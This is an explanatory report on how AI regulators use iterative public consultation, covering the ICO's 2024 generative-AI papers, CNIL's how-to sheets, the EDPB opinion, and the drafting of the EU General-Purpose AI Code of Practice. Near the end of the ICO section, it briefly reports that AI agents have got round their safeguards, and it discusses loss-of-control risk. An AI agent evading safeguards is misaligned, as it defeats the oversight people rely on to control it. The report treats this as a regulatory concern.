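# Iterative public consultation as a way of regulating fast-moving AI

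## What is iterative consultation, and why do regulators use it for AI?

In a public consultation, a public body asks outsiders for their views on a rule, or on a problem that may need a rule, before it decides. The consultation becomes iterative when the body publishes a text or a position, takes comments, revises it and invites comment at least once more. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) often use this process. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and France's CNIL, which enforce data protection law, have published positions on AI, collected comments and revised them. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, as large language models can. It oversaw several drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) of July 2025. European standards bodies also work through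 drafts and comments, but more slowly.

### Forms of consultation

The forms of consultation differ mainly in how much text exists when outsiders first see it and in who writes it. In a call for evidence, officials ask open questions about a problem before drafting anything, then use the answers to decide whether to write a rule and what to put in it. US agencies often call this a request for comment. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, issued one on AI models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Australia's government often starts from a discussion paper, as it did for AI in 2023. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares these two consultations with a third in Colombia.

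Notice and comment starts from a finished proposal. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and to let the public comment before the final rule takes effect. American courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that wants to go further must publish a new notice and start again. The procedure gives commenters strong rights, but it also discourages the agency from changing its text very much.

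When consultation uses repeated drafts, officials or experts write the text, but outsiders see it several times. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code showed participants two versions before opening the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to written feedback until 30 March 2025.

In multi-stakeholder drafting, people outside the regulator help write the text. The legal basis for the Code is Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. It allows the AI Office to invite providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the market, to help draw up a code, along with national authorities. Civil society, academia and the rest of industry "may support the process". Model providers therefore have a more direct role than other companies, academics and civil society groups.

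In consensus standard-setting, committees of experts from national standards bodies write the text and try to settle objections as they go. A public enquiry and a vote normally follow. The European committee that writes AI standards belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of those national bodies.

### One cycle, step by step

A consultation cycle begins with scoping, when officials settle which matters are open and which they have already decided. Comments on the decided matters will change nothing, though respondents may not know this. Officials then write the questions, whose wording influences the answers, and design the response form. Colombia's science ministry asked respondents for their sex, ethnicity and disability status but paid less attention to affiliation, and Aaronson and Moreno then struggled to tell which comments came from organisations.

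The body running a consultation also has to publicize it. None of the three governments in *Lost in Translation* advertised its call widely, and in each country less than one percent of the population replied. Hardly any technical consultation could reach one percent, but the raw counts were also small: 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Written responses leave a record, and Australia published 447 of its submissions. It released no details of who attended its roundtables and virtual town hall, so outsiders cannot check who spoke there.

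Officials then sort the comments by theme and type of sender, weigh them and decide. Afterwards they should publish a response analysis, which reports who answered, what they said and what the body decided. Governments skip this step more often than any other. According to the OECD's *Simpler, more streamlined and smarter regulations are required* (2025), only 33% of member countries give direct feedback to the people they consult. Without this feedback there is no feedback loop, meaning that people cannot trace a comment to a visible change or to a stated reason for leaving the text unchanged.

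California has an unusually complete record of one consultation cycle. An expert group convened by the state's governor published a draft in March 2025 with a feedback form and received over 60 submissions. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), has a chapter that summarises the comments and explains how the group incorporated them. It names no commenters, so readers can see that the text changed but usually cannot tell whose comments led to the changes. Nobody had a chance to comment on the revised text, so by the definition above the consultation was not iterative.

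A second round lets respondents see what the regulator did with their first comments while the text can still change, so they can point out any objections it misread or ignored. But each extra round takes staff time that most charities, unlike large companies, don't have.

### Why regulators of AI turn to it

Regulators most often cite the speed of technological change as their reason for consulting iteratively. Legal scholars call the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with this change the "pacing problem"; *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces it to work by Moses in 2007 and by Marchant and colleagues in 2011. The EU AI Act is an example. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 on the model of EU product-safety law, which assumes that a product has a specific purpose. General-purpose models have no specific purpose, and *Mapping the Regulatory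 Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes how legislators had to add provisions for them before the Act could pass. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The last of its rules for high-risk systems will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

Waiting until the technology settles also has a drawback. In 1980 David Collingridge described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, governments can still steer a technology but do not know its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. With repeated consultation, regulators try to manage this dilemma by committing themselves early, in a form that is easy to revise, and gathering evidence as it arrives.

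Firms also know things that officials do not. The OECD's *Regulating for the future*, a chapter of its 2025 review of regulatory policy, warns that gaps in information about a technology's risks and how it is likely to develop build up quickly and leave policymakers unable to judge what to regulate, or how. Asking the firms is the obvious remedy, but the people who understand AI best often have a stake in how governments regulate it.

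*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) counts the evidence, from formal citations to passing references, in 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US regulations. Business comments contained less evidence than others of the same length, while those from governments, universities and civil society included significantly more research and legal sources. This suggests that an open call for comments is a poor way to get firms to share what they know. It does not show that firms have little to teach regulators, because counting the evidence in comments cannot measure what a company knows about its own unreleased model.

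Finally, guidance is easier to revise than statute. Amending the AI Act took a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of Parliament and Council, whereas a regulator can rewrite its guidance on its own authority. Article 56 of the Act also directs the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes. However, officials can loosen guidance as quickly as they can tighten it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed legal system rarely needs to respond to new technology, that early rules may lock in early designs, and that policy debate fails to offer legal stability. Guidance that regulators revise often is less likely to lock in a design, but it is also less stable, and a company deciding today how to train a model may care more about stability. The article also cites Thomas McGarity's 1992 account of how accumulated procedural and analytical requirements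 slowed American rulemaking and discouraged agencies from updating their rules. Consultation is one of those requirements, so a regulator that adds rounds to keep up with AI can end up further behind.

### Agile governance, the official version

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that issues non-binding policy standards, turned this reasoning into advice in its *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021). Ministers called for "more adaptive, iterative, and flexible regulatory assessment cycles" and wanted governments to engage the public, including small firms, early and throughout the policy cycle. They also favoured approaches without legal force, provided governments can monitor the results.

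The OECD's *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* advises governments to move from "regulate and forget" to "adapt and learn", treat consultation as a continuing process, and accept analysis that is more frequent "if sometimes less thorough". The OECD concedes that flexibility gives officials more discretion and may reduce predictability and legal protection. To address this, it recommends broad, continuous public engagement and close monitoring. Under this approach, consultation has to supply some of the legitimacy that a statute gets from a vote in parliament.

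Aaronson and Moreno object that the OECD never explained how governments could be agile, inclusive and protective of rights all at once. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Unpacking the OECD Recommendation on Agile Regulatory Governance* (2021) interprets the recommendation as a sign that the OECD values regulation that promotes innovation, which is a narrower aim than keeping rules up to date. In practice, by the OECD's own account, its members are worse at evaluating rules after adoption than at any other part of the regulatory process, and "adapt and learn" depends on that evaluation.

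### Who decides, and with what legal force

A data protection authority interprets existing law. It cannot add duties to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation or its UK counterpart, and its guidance does not bind the courts. Companies still take the guidance seriously because the authority also investigates complaints and issues fines. In the UK, the ICO's statutory codes carry more legal weight, because the Data Protection Act 2018 requires courts to take them into account where they are relevant.

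The Code is voluntary. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate some other adequate means of compliance. The Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and may impose common rules if it is not. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union, so approval can no longer turn a negotiated code into a rule for every provider.

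CEN and CENELEC have no enforcement role, but their standards can have the strongest legal effect of all. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Following the Code does not create this presumption, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first citation, of a standard on quality management, came on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). By then, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. These delays show that instruments softer than statute are not always faster.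 Lewis and colleagues also observe that large multinationals supply most of the people who write standards, because few others can afford to keep experts on such work for years.

### How much say the public gets

The International Association for Public Participation, known as IAP2, sorts participation into five levels, according to what the organiser promises the public.

| Level | What the organiser does | What it promises |
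|---|---|---|
| Inform | Provides balanced information | To keep people informed |
| Consult | Seeks feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, to ask for views on drafts, and to report how input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Works with the public throughout | To reflect people's concerns directly in the options, and to report back |
| Collaborate | Shares each part of the decision, including the choice of solution | To build advice into the decision as far as possible |
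| Empower | Leaves the final decision to the public | To carry out what the public decides |

IAP2's Australasian site describes different levels of participation as legitimate for different goals, time frames and resources, so a higher level is not automatically better. For example, few people would want a public vote on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. But a regulator that collects comments and publishes no reasons breaks the promise of even the second level, "consult".

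Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* points out that IAP2's spectrum shows participation only at its most constructive and leaves out broken promises. IAP2 is reviewing the design, and participants in IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* asked for stronger promises and questioned the word "consult". A single process can also operate at several levels of the spectrum at once. Working-group members and plenary observers could comment on the third draft of the Code, while other readers got a website with the text and explanations.

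### Three tests

These bodies differ widely, but they can be compared by who takes part, what changes in the text, and whether they consider frontier risk. Frontier risk means severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Aaronson and Moreno put five questions to each government, about the timing of the call, background materials, outreach, participants and use of the feedback. Their questions overlap with the first two points of comparison but do not cover frontier risk.

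Submission counts give only a partial picture of who takes part, since one company may sit in every working group while a hundred individuals each send a single letter. Changes in the text are easier to see, by comparing successive drafts, but harder to explain. A clause that disappears after firms objected to it may have been removed for other reasons, and several groups may have asked for the same cut. The best evidence that a regulator responded to a submission is a change that matches a specific request, along with the regulator's reason for making it. A refusal with reasons also counts as a response, because it completes the feedback loop.

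A run of changes in industry's favour also does not establish regulatory capture, in which an industry acts to steer rules away from the public interest. When the Commission published the Code, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen praised it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Critics can read this as an admission of capture, and supporters as a sign that the consultation worked.

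The frontier-risk test has to account for each consultation's remit. Article 56 of the AI Act directs the AI Office to aim for codes that cover systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Data protection law covers personal data, so an ICO or CNIL consultation may contain nothing on loss of control even if nobody rejected the subject. The Commission's request to the standards bodies covered high-risk systems, such as AI in hiring or medical devices, but not general-purpose models. A final text may therefore omit a risk because nobody raised it, because the regulator heard the concern and rejected it, or because it was out of scope from the start, and readers need the record of each round to find out which.

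## How do data protection authorities consult on AI, and what has it changed?

The UK's ICO left an unusually detailed record of its consultation on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. Between January and August 2024 it published five papers on how existing data protection law applies to these systems and took comments on each. In December it published one analysis of the responses to all five (ICO, 2024), which lets readers see much of what came of the comments.

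Each paper had a single round of comments, so the series was not iterative in the strict sense. However, the ICO promised that once Parliament had passed a pending data bill, the regulator would update its main AI guidance, add generative AI to it and consult on the new text.

### The five questions

Under the UK GDPR, an organisation can handle personal data (information about an identifiable person) only if it has one of six lawful bases. In its January paper, the ICO asked which basis could cover web scraping, in which developers use automated software to copy large amounts of material from websites to train models. The ICO ruled out five, including consent and contract. That left "legitimate interests", which a developer can rely on only after passing a three-part test. The developer's purpose must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for that purpose, and the interests of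 the people concerned must not override it.

The February paper covered purpose limitation, the rule that organisations must collect data for a stated purpose and not use it for incompatible ones. The ICO treated training a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, each needing its own explanation. A company that wants to train on data it already holds must also check that training is compatible with the reason it collected the data.

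In April the ICO said that how accurate training data and outputs must be depends on how the tool is used. A tool that suggests story ideas can invent things, but one that people consult for facts needs to be much more accurate, and developers should tell users how far to trust it.

In May it turned to individual rights, such as the right to see, correct or erase data about oneself. These rights are hard to apply when the data is in a training set of billions of documents, and even harder when a trained model can reproduce it.

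In its August paper, the ICO asked who is legally responsible. The law separates controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who act on a controller's instructions. Developers that sell access to a closed model often call themselves processors once a customer starts using the model. The ICO thought the developer and customer would more often be joint controllers, because the developer has already made many of the important decisions.

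### Who answered, and how many

| Paper (2024) | Organisations + public | Survey + email | Survey respondents who agreed | Largest sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraping (January) | 77 + 16 = 93 | 31 + 47 = 78 | 19 of 31 (61%) | Creative industries, 18 |
| Purpose limitation (February) | 46 + 1 = 47 | 16 + 30 = 46 | 12 of 16 (75%) | Creative industries, 14 |
| Accuracy (April) | 25 + 1 = 26 | 9 + 17 = 26 | 4 of 9 (44%) | Creative industries, 8 |
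| Individual rights (May) | 28 + 3 = 31 | 6 + 22 = 28 | 3 of 6 (50%) | Creative industries, 11 |
| Controllership (August) | 16 + 1 = 17 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 of 7 (71%) | Technology, 5 |
| All five | 192 + 22 = 214 | 69 + 125 = 194 | 43 of 69 (62%) | |

The ICO reports the figures for each paper and the totals of 192 organisations and 22 members of the public; the other totals are added up from those figures. The two ways of counting agree only for the accuracy paper. For web scraping, 15 respondents are missing from the count by channel, and the ICO doesn't explain why. The smaller gaps for purpose limitation, individual rights and controllership each equal the number of members of the public who answered, so the ICO may have included those people in its figure for organisations. That wouldn't explain the web scraping gap of 15, because 16 members of the public answered that paper.

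The figure of 192 is exactly the sum of the five separate counts, so a trade body that answered three papers was probably counted three times. The number of distinct organisations is likely to be smaller.

The agreement rates come from very few people and cover only the online survey. The ICO gives no equivalent figure for the 125 emailed responses, which are most of the total. The 75% who agreed on purpose limitation are 12 respondents. On accuracy, as many survey respondents were unsure as agreed. On individual rights, one person changing their answer would have moved the rate by 17 percentage points.

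Creative industries were the largest group on four of the five papers and sent 52 responses in all. They had a stake because their members' work and likenesses are in the training data. The technology sector was the largest group only on controllership, the paper that most directly affects developers' liability, and just one creative respondent answered it. Only 22 individuals replied, 16 of them on web scraping. The ICO also held three roundtables, and the British Screen Forum, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body) and techUK (a technology trade association) helped bring in the creative sector, civil society and technology firms.

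### What moved

The clearest change concerns whether developers need to scrape the web. The ICO's *Generative AI first call for evidence* stated that most generative AI training was only possible with the volume of data obtained through large-scale scraping. The ICO saw little evidence that smaller, proprietary databases would be enough, and asked for views on this.

Creative industry respondents argued that developers could license datasets from publishers, and the ICO received evidence that some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. Developers replied that they could not get the necessary quantity and variety of data without scraping. In December the ICO concluded that the question was not settled. It now expects developers that scrape to explain why they could not use another source.

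The change is modest. Developers can still rely on legitimate interests, and the ICO never said that scraping is unnecessary. Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025), a law firm's analysis, found no drastic change of direction. But after December developers had to make their own case that scraping was needed, whereas in January they could have pointed to the ICO's own understanding that it was.

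Although 61% of survey respondents had agreed with the January analysis, the ICO changed its view because it had asked for a particular fact and someone supplied it. The creative industries' broader legal argument, that scraping copyright works is unlawful and so cannot have a lawful basis, had much less effect. The ICO accepted that processing which breaks copyright law also breaks data protection law, but declined to judge whether scraping breaks copyright law.

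Respondents from the creative industries also asked the regulator to consider consent as a basis. It refused because developers have no relationship with the people whose data they scrape, those people could not have foreseen this use, and they could hardly withdraw consent if that meant retraining the model. Because the regulator gave its reasons, people who disagree can respond to them.

The other refinement came from the May paper on individual rights, where the ICO mentioned Article 11 of the UK GDPR. That article relaxes some duties for organisations that cannot tell whose data they hold. Technology trade bodies used it to argue that if a developer cannot identify the person, the data in the model is not personal data. In its response the ICO warned developers against using Article 11 to avoid their obligations. They must show that they cannot identify the person, and must let that person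 supply details that would make identification possible. The ICO also told organisations to build in safeguards from the start. It doubted that output filters, which developers favour, are enough, because they hide data without removing it from the model.

Both refinements, and one smaller addition, went against what developers had asked for. In the addition, the ICO told developers to count financial harm when they weigh people's interests, and gave the example of a fashion model who loses work to a digital copy of herself. The example resembles the creative sector's complaints, though the ICO does not say where it came from.

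### What stayed the same

The ICO kept its positions on purpose limitation, accuracy and controllership. Developers had wanted a looser reading of purpose limitation because, they said, nobody can list in advance everything a general model might do. Civil society groups argued that if nobody can state a specific purpose, the processing fails the test. The ICO accepted neither argument. Respondents on all sides asked for worked examples of a sufficiently specific purpose, but the ICO promised only to consider them for a later version of its guidance.

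A large developer objected that it could not check the accuracy of personal data in a training set, because there is nothing reliable to check it against. The ICO agreed that this was difficult but kept the duty to understand and be open about the quality of the data.

The ICO was bluntest about who counts as a controller. Some respondents suggested that developers could be processors rather than controllers when they use a customer's data to improve their own models, since the customer benefits too. The ICO disagreed, saying that a developer that uses data for its own purposes is a controller.

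### Safeguards without evidence

Developers and trade bodies told the ICO that they had ways to protect people, including licence terms, output filters and technical measures still in development. The ICO had asked for proof that such measures work. On web scraping, it found that responses offered theoretical or proof-of-concept suggestions but otherwise lacked "sufficient verifiable evidence" to assess the measures. On accuracy, it received little evidence on whether technical measures would work in practice. On individual rights, it said that neither developers nor the wider industry had sent clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures.

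*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found that business comments on American rules also contained comparatively little evidence. The ICO warned that, without evidence of safeguards, developers may struggle to show that people's interests do not override their own, and so may fail the third part of the test. In its blog post *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), the regulator complained of a serious lack of transparency about training data and said the responses showed that this was damaging public trust.

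Evidence on costs was no better. About 100 respondents answered questions about the effect of the ICO's positions on their organisations, but few gave details. None of those who answered on purpose limitation could supply a figure. The published summary also has problems. The ICO calls the 39% who expected both costs and benefits a "majority", and the reputational benefits row of its impact table gives a total of 15, although the entries add up to 27.

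The ICO made no major changes in response to this feedback, and suggested that low engagement could mean limited concern. It could equally mean that respondents found the questions hard to answer, or that firms did not want to disclose their costs to a regulator.

### CNIL's how-to sheets

France's CNIL consults on more practical material: drafts of short how-to sheets that tell developers how to follow the law at each step of building a system. According to CNIL's *AI how-to sheets on building datasets for the design of AI systems* (2024), it opened its first consultation on 11 October 2023, with eight sheets on building training datasets. The consultation lasted two months and drew 43 contributions, and CNIL published the final sheets on 8 April 2024. A webinar presentation by CNIL (2024) lists examples of what it changed or clarified: the scope of the advice, how it fits with the EU's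 draft AI law, the use of scraping tools, and the publication of impact assessments, in which organisations assess the privacy risks of what they do.

CNIL opened a second consultation on 10 June 2024. According to LexBlog, it covered seven new sheets and a questionnaire on when the GDPR applies to an AI model trained on personal data. The questionnaire is the more interesting part because CNIL asked for views before drafting a sheet on the subject. In June 2025, CNIL's *Questionnaire sur l’application du RGPD aux modèles d’IA* (2025) reported that the answers had fed into the second set of final sheets, which had eight, including one on models. Respondents therefore helped shape that sheet from the beginning but had no draft of it to criticise.

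CNIL published its summaries of the second consultation by topic. Its *Fiches pratiques sur l'information et l'exercice des droits* (2025), on informing people and respecting their rights, came out in February. The summaries on legitimate interests and on data annotation and security are dated June 2025, a year after the consultation opened. Publishing in batches let CNIL finish the easier sheets first, but developers waited longest for its advice on legitimate interests, which determines whether they can train on scraped data.

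CNIL's 43 contributions are not directly comparable with the ICO's 214, because one French contribution may represent dozens of companies. In its first consultation, *Fiches pratiques sur la constitution de bases de données d’apprentissage* (2023), CNIL asked organisations to combine their internal comments into one contribution or to go through their trade federation. It also promised to keep contributions confidential, except that it might summarise them and that people could request them under France's access-to-documents law. Officials can handle pooled, unpublished comments more quickly, but outsiders have to trust the summary.

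CNIL changed its advice on web scraping tools in the first French round and consulted on a separate draft sheet about scraping in the second. This was the closest either authority came to asking twice about the same thing.

### The European Data Protection Board's faster route

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In September 2024, Ireland's authority, which supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there, asked the Board for an opinion on AI models. Under Article 64 of the GDPR, the Board has eight weeks to answer once the file is complete, and can extend this by six weeks if the subject is complex. It held one stakeholder event, on 5 November, and adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December.

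The Irish authority had asked when a model counts as anonymous, how developers can rely on legitimate interests, and what happens if someone trained a model unlawfully. The Board answered that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities must check case by case that the chance of extracting someone's data, directly or by querying the model, is insignificant. For legitimate interests, the Board applied the same three-part test as the ICO and listed measures that could help a developer pass. It said that unlawful training can affect the lawfulness of later use, unless the developer has since made the model anonymous.

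So a process of about fourteen weeks with one event reached much the same legal framework as a year of papers and roundtables in the UK. Consultation may add little to a fixed legal test, but it can help with questions of fact, where outsiders' knowledge is most useful. The ICO's clearest change was on such a question, whether developers have an alternative to scraping.

The Board's speed affected other consultations. CNIL was still working through its questionnaire when the Board answered the questionnaire's central question. An authority that departs from a Board opinion can face a binding decision, so by then French respondents were influencing the details of an answer that others had largely settled. The Board later returned to scraping with draft guidelines, which it did put out for public comment. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, the 2026 draft would in some cases tolerate a scraper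 accidentally collecting sensitive data, such as health information, under four conditions that include a lack of intent and measures to prevent the data from spreading.

### From positions to a statutory code

The ICO's promised second round has been slow to arrive. In July 2026 it still referred readers of its website to the 2024 response for its policy positions on generative AI, so a report on a consultation had in effect become the guidance.

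Meanwhile, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law. It gave the ICO a new principal objective and, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), a list of matters to consider that includes promoting innovation and competition. The Act also relaxed the rules on fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. The Act affected web scraping less. It created a new lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interests", but according to CMS's *UK data protection*, this is separate from the ordinary legitimate interests test and does not amend it. The legal grounds for the 2024 position on scraping therefore remain.

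The ICO had promised a consultation on automated decisions by the end of 2025, but Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* reported that it had slipped to winter. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). This time the ICO published full draft guidance with a draft impact assessment, and asked respondents about both. It had also opened a consultation on guidance for research on 27 February, as regulators were paying more attention to large datasets for AI research (Privacy Laws & Business, 2026).

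Since 12 May 2026 the ICO has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. An independent panel will examine the code before it reaches Parliament. Like the ICO's other statutory codes, it will carry a weight in court that the 2024 positions lack. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects it to take effect in 2027 (*The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026). If it does, some of the questions that the ICO first raised in January 2024 will have gone three years without a statutory answer.

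For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, the ICO is following something closer to a repeated cycle. In January 2026 it promised workshops with industry and invited evidence for the code. On 8 October it opened a 37-page call for evidence, described in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The call covers six themes, from security to lawful processing, and for each the ICO sets out the problem, what it already expects and where it wants evidence. The answers will inform both guidance and the code, so respondents may be able to see how the ICO used their evidence.

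### Commitments from developers

On the same day, the ICO announced that ten large developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (Privacy Laws & Business), Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and Apple agreed to add details on training purposes and data filters to its documents. X and xAI are absent because the ICO was already investigating them.

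It is hard to say how much of this came from the consultation. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) presents the commitments as following a call for evidence, while Privacy Laws & Business credits the ICO's monitoring of developers and direct contact with them. The two accounts are compatible. Transparency was the ICO's main complaint in December 2024 and is the main subject of the commitments. Yet companies that had offered little proof in a voluntary consultation made changes only after the ICO, which can fine them, examined their practices.

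The ICO has also returned to some matters that respondents raised in 2024. Many brought up special category data, the law's term for sensitive information such as health or religion, although none of the five papers focused on it, and the ICO said it was looking into the subject. Jameson reports that in October 2026 the ICO set out expectations for developers on five topics, including special category data and whether models themselves contain personal data. In 2024 the ICO had said the second of these needed more research.

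Heaton notes that the ICO admits nobody has solved the hardest question of 2024, which is how to remove a person's details from a trained model. The ICO now says that current training practices make compliance technically difficult. Consultation let the ICO find this mismatch between the law and the technology, but the ICO has no power to fix it. It is raising the limits of the law with the government, which has begun its own call for evidence, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*.

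### Why frontier risk hardly appears

The ICO's response analysis does not mention AI helping with weapons or loss of human control. The ICO's January 2024 paper briefly mentions cyberattacks, listing hackers' use of a model to write phishing emails among the possible harms to individuals. The ICO cautions that its summary of responses does not record every view, so a respondent may have raised frontier risk and been left out of it.

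The legal test explains most of the ICO's silence on models that could help someone make a pathogen. When a developer relies on legitimate interests, it weighs its own purpose against the interests of the people whose data it uses. A tailored phishing email fits that comparison easily, because it harms an identifiable person and may draw on their data. A model that helps make a pathogen threatens everyone, whether or not their data was in the training set, and removing all personal data from that set might leave the danger unchanged. Data protection law gives the ICO no obvious way to weigh that risk, however seriously its staff take it.

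Some respondents thought data protection law could be used to address problems that belong to other regulators, mostly copyright. The ICO listed this among the "misconceptions" it wanted to correct and said it could not give guidance on legal requirements outside data protection and information law. It acknowledged concerns about deepfakes and misinformation and pointed to online safety, copyright and criminal law. A commenter worried about loss of control would have had fewer options, because no other regulator or statute had clear responsibility for it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' parliamentary inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), listed fragmented regulation and the limits of regulatory action among the problems with existing protections.

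CNIL and the EDPB work under the same kind of law, so the same limits apply to them. The UK's new legislation does little to change those limits. It lists public and national security among the matters for the ICO to consider, but only in its data protection work. For the AI code, by contrast, the government has excluded national security matters from what the independent panel may examine, as Arnold & Porter explains.

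Agents may bring the ICO closer to the issue of loss of control. Heaton reports that the ICO contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, one of the behaviours that people concerned about the issue worry about most. In its call for evidence, the ICO asks about the security of agents and about logging, both of which would help detect such behaviour. But the ICO can act only when an agent handles personal data, so even a serious incident in which an agent got round its safeguards would fall outside the consultation if no personal data was involved.

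## How did the EU AI Office consult on its Code for general-purpose AI?

The EU AI Office consulted outsiders on the Code four times between July 2024 and March 2025, first through a set of opening questions and then on three successive drafts. This made the consultation fully iterative, unlike the ICO's five papers. The Code consultation was also far more contentious than the ICO's. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, places the Code at the centre of "heated discussions", many of them about who had influence with the chairs.

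### From the opening call to the final text

Article 56 of the AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, nine months after the Act entered into force. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began, the Commission could write common rules itself, so providers could not avoid the law by letting the talks fail.

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a consultation on general-purpose models and invited people to apply to help draft the Code. The chairs later counted 427 submissions, while the European Commission's web page about the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the number as more than 430. The difference is unexplained but too small to matter.

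The Office left the drafting to thirteen independent experts, whom it appointed as chairs and vice-chairs. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and a balance of gender and geography. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Of the other two groups, one dealt with risk assessment and the other with transparency and copyright. The rules on transparency and copyright were for general-purpose models at large, while the rest applied only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

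Nearly 1,000 participants joined the kick-off meeting on 30 September 2024. In each drafting round that followed, the chairs published a draft, the working groups met online, the chairs held separate workshops with model providers, and participants sent written comments through a survey.

| Text | Published | Written comments closed | Days to comment | Responses, by the chairs' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
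| Opening consultation | 30 July 2024 | September 2024 | | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | Not given |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | No further round | | |

The consultation ran on a tight schedule. The chairs had 21 days to read 354 responses to the first draft and write the second, which participants then had to study over Christmas and New Year. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists the governance meeting on 16 January and the copyright meeting on 17 January, after the survey had closed. Participants who changed their minds in those meetings had to wait for the March survey to say so in writing.

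The last stage was much slower. The final Code came 102 days after comments closed on the third draft, and Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission* reports that it was more than two months past the deadline. The chairs had acknowledged in the third draft that they needed more time for consultation and that the text still lacked the clarity they expected of the final version. But there was no fourth public draft, so participants never had a chance to comment on the last set of changes.

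On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. The signatories have since had their own channel, the Signatory Taskforce.

### What the Office's totals count

In its closing message to participants, the AI Office thanked more than 1,400 stakeholders and reported 18 working-group meetings and plenaries and more than 1,600 feedback responses across the three drafts. CEPIC, a picture-agency trade association that took part, reproduces the message in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

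The figure of 1,400 probably counts people, because far fewer organisations were approved. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, puts the number at nearly 400. An organisation could send different staff to different working groups, and each person would add to the total.

The figure of 1,600 is harder to reconcile with the chairs' counts. They received 690 responses to the first two drafts together, so reaching 1,600 by the same measure would have taken more than 900 on the third, nearly three times as many as on either earlier draft. The Office more likely counted forms. After the first draft, participants could fill in a general form and separate forms for individual working groups, so one organisation could return several.

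The 18 meetings are those open to all categories of stakeholder, and do not include the workshops for model providers, which had reached their fourth round by late March 2025.

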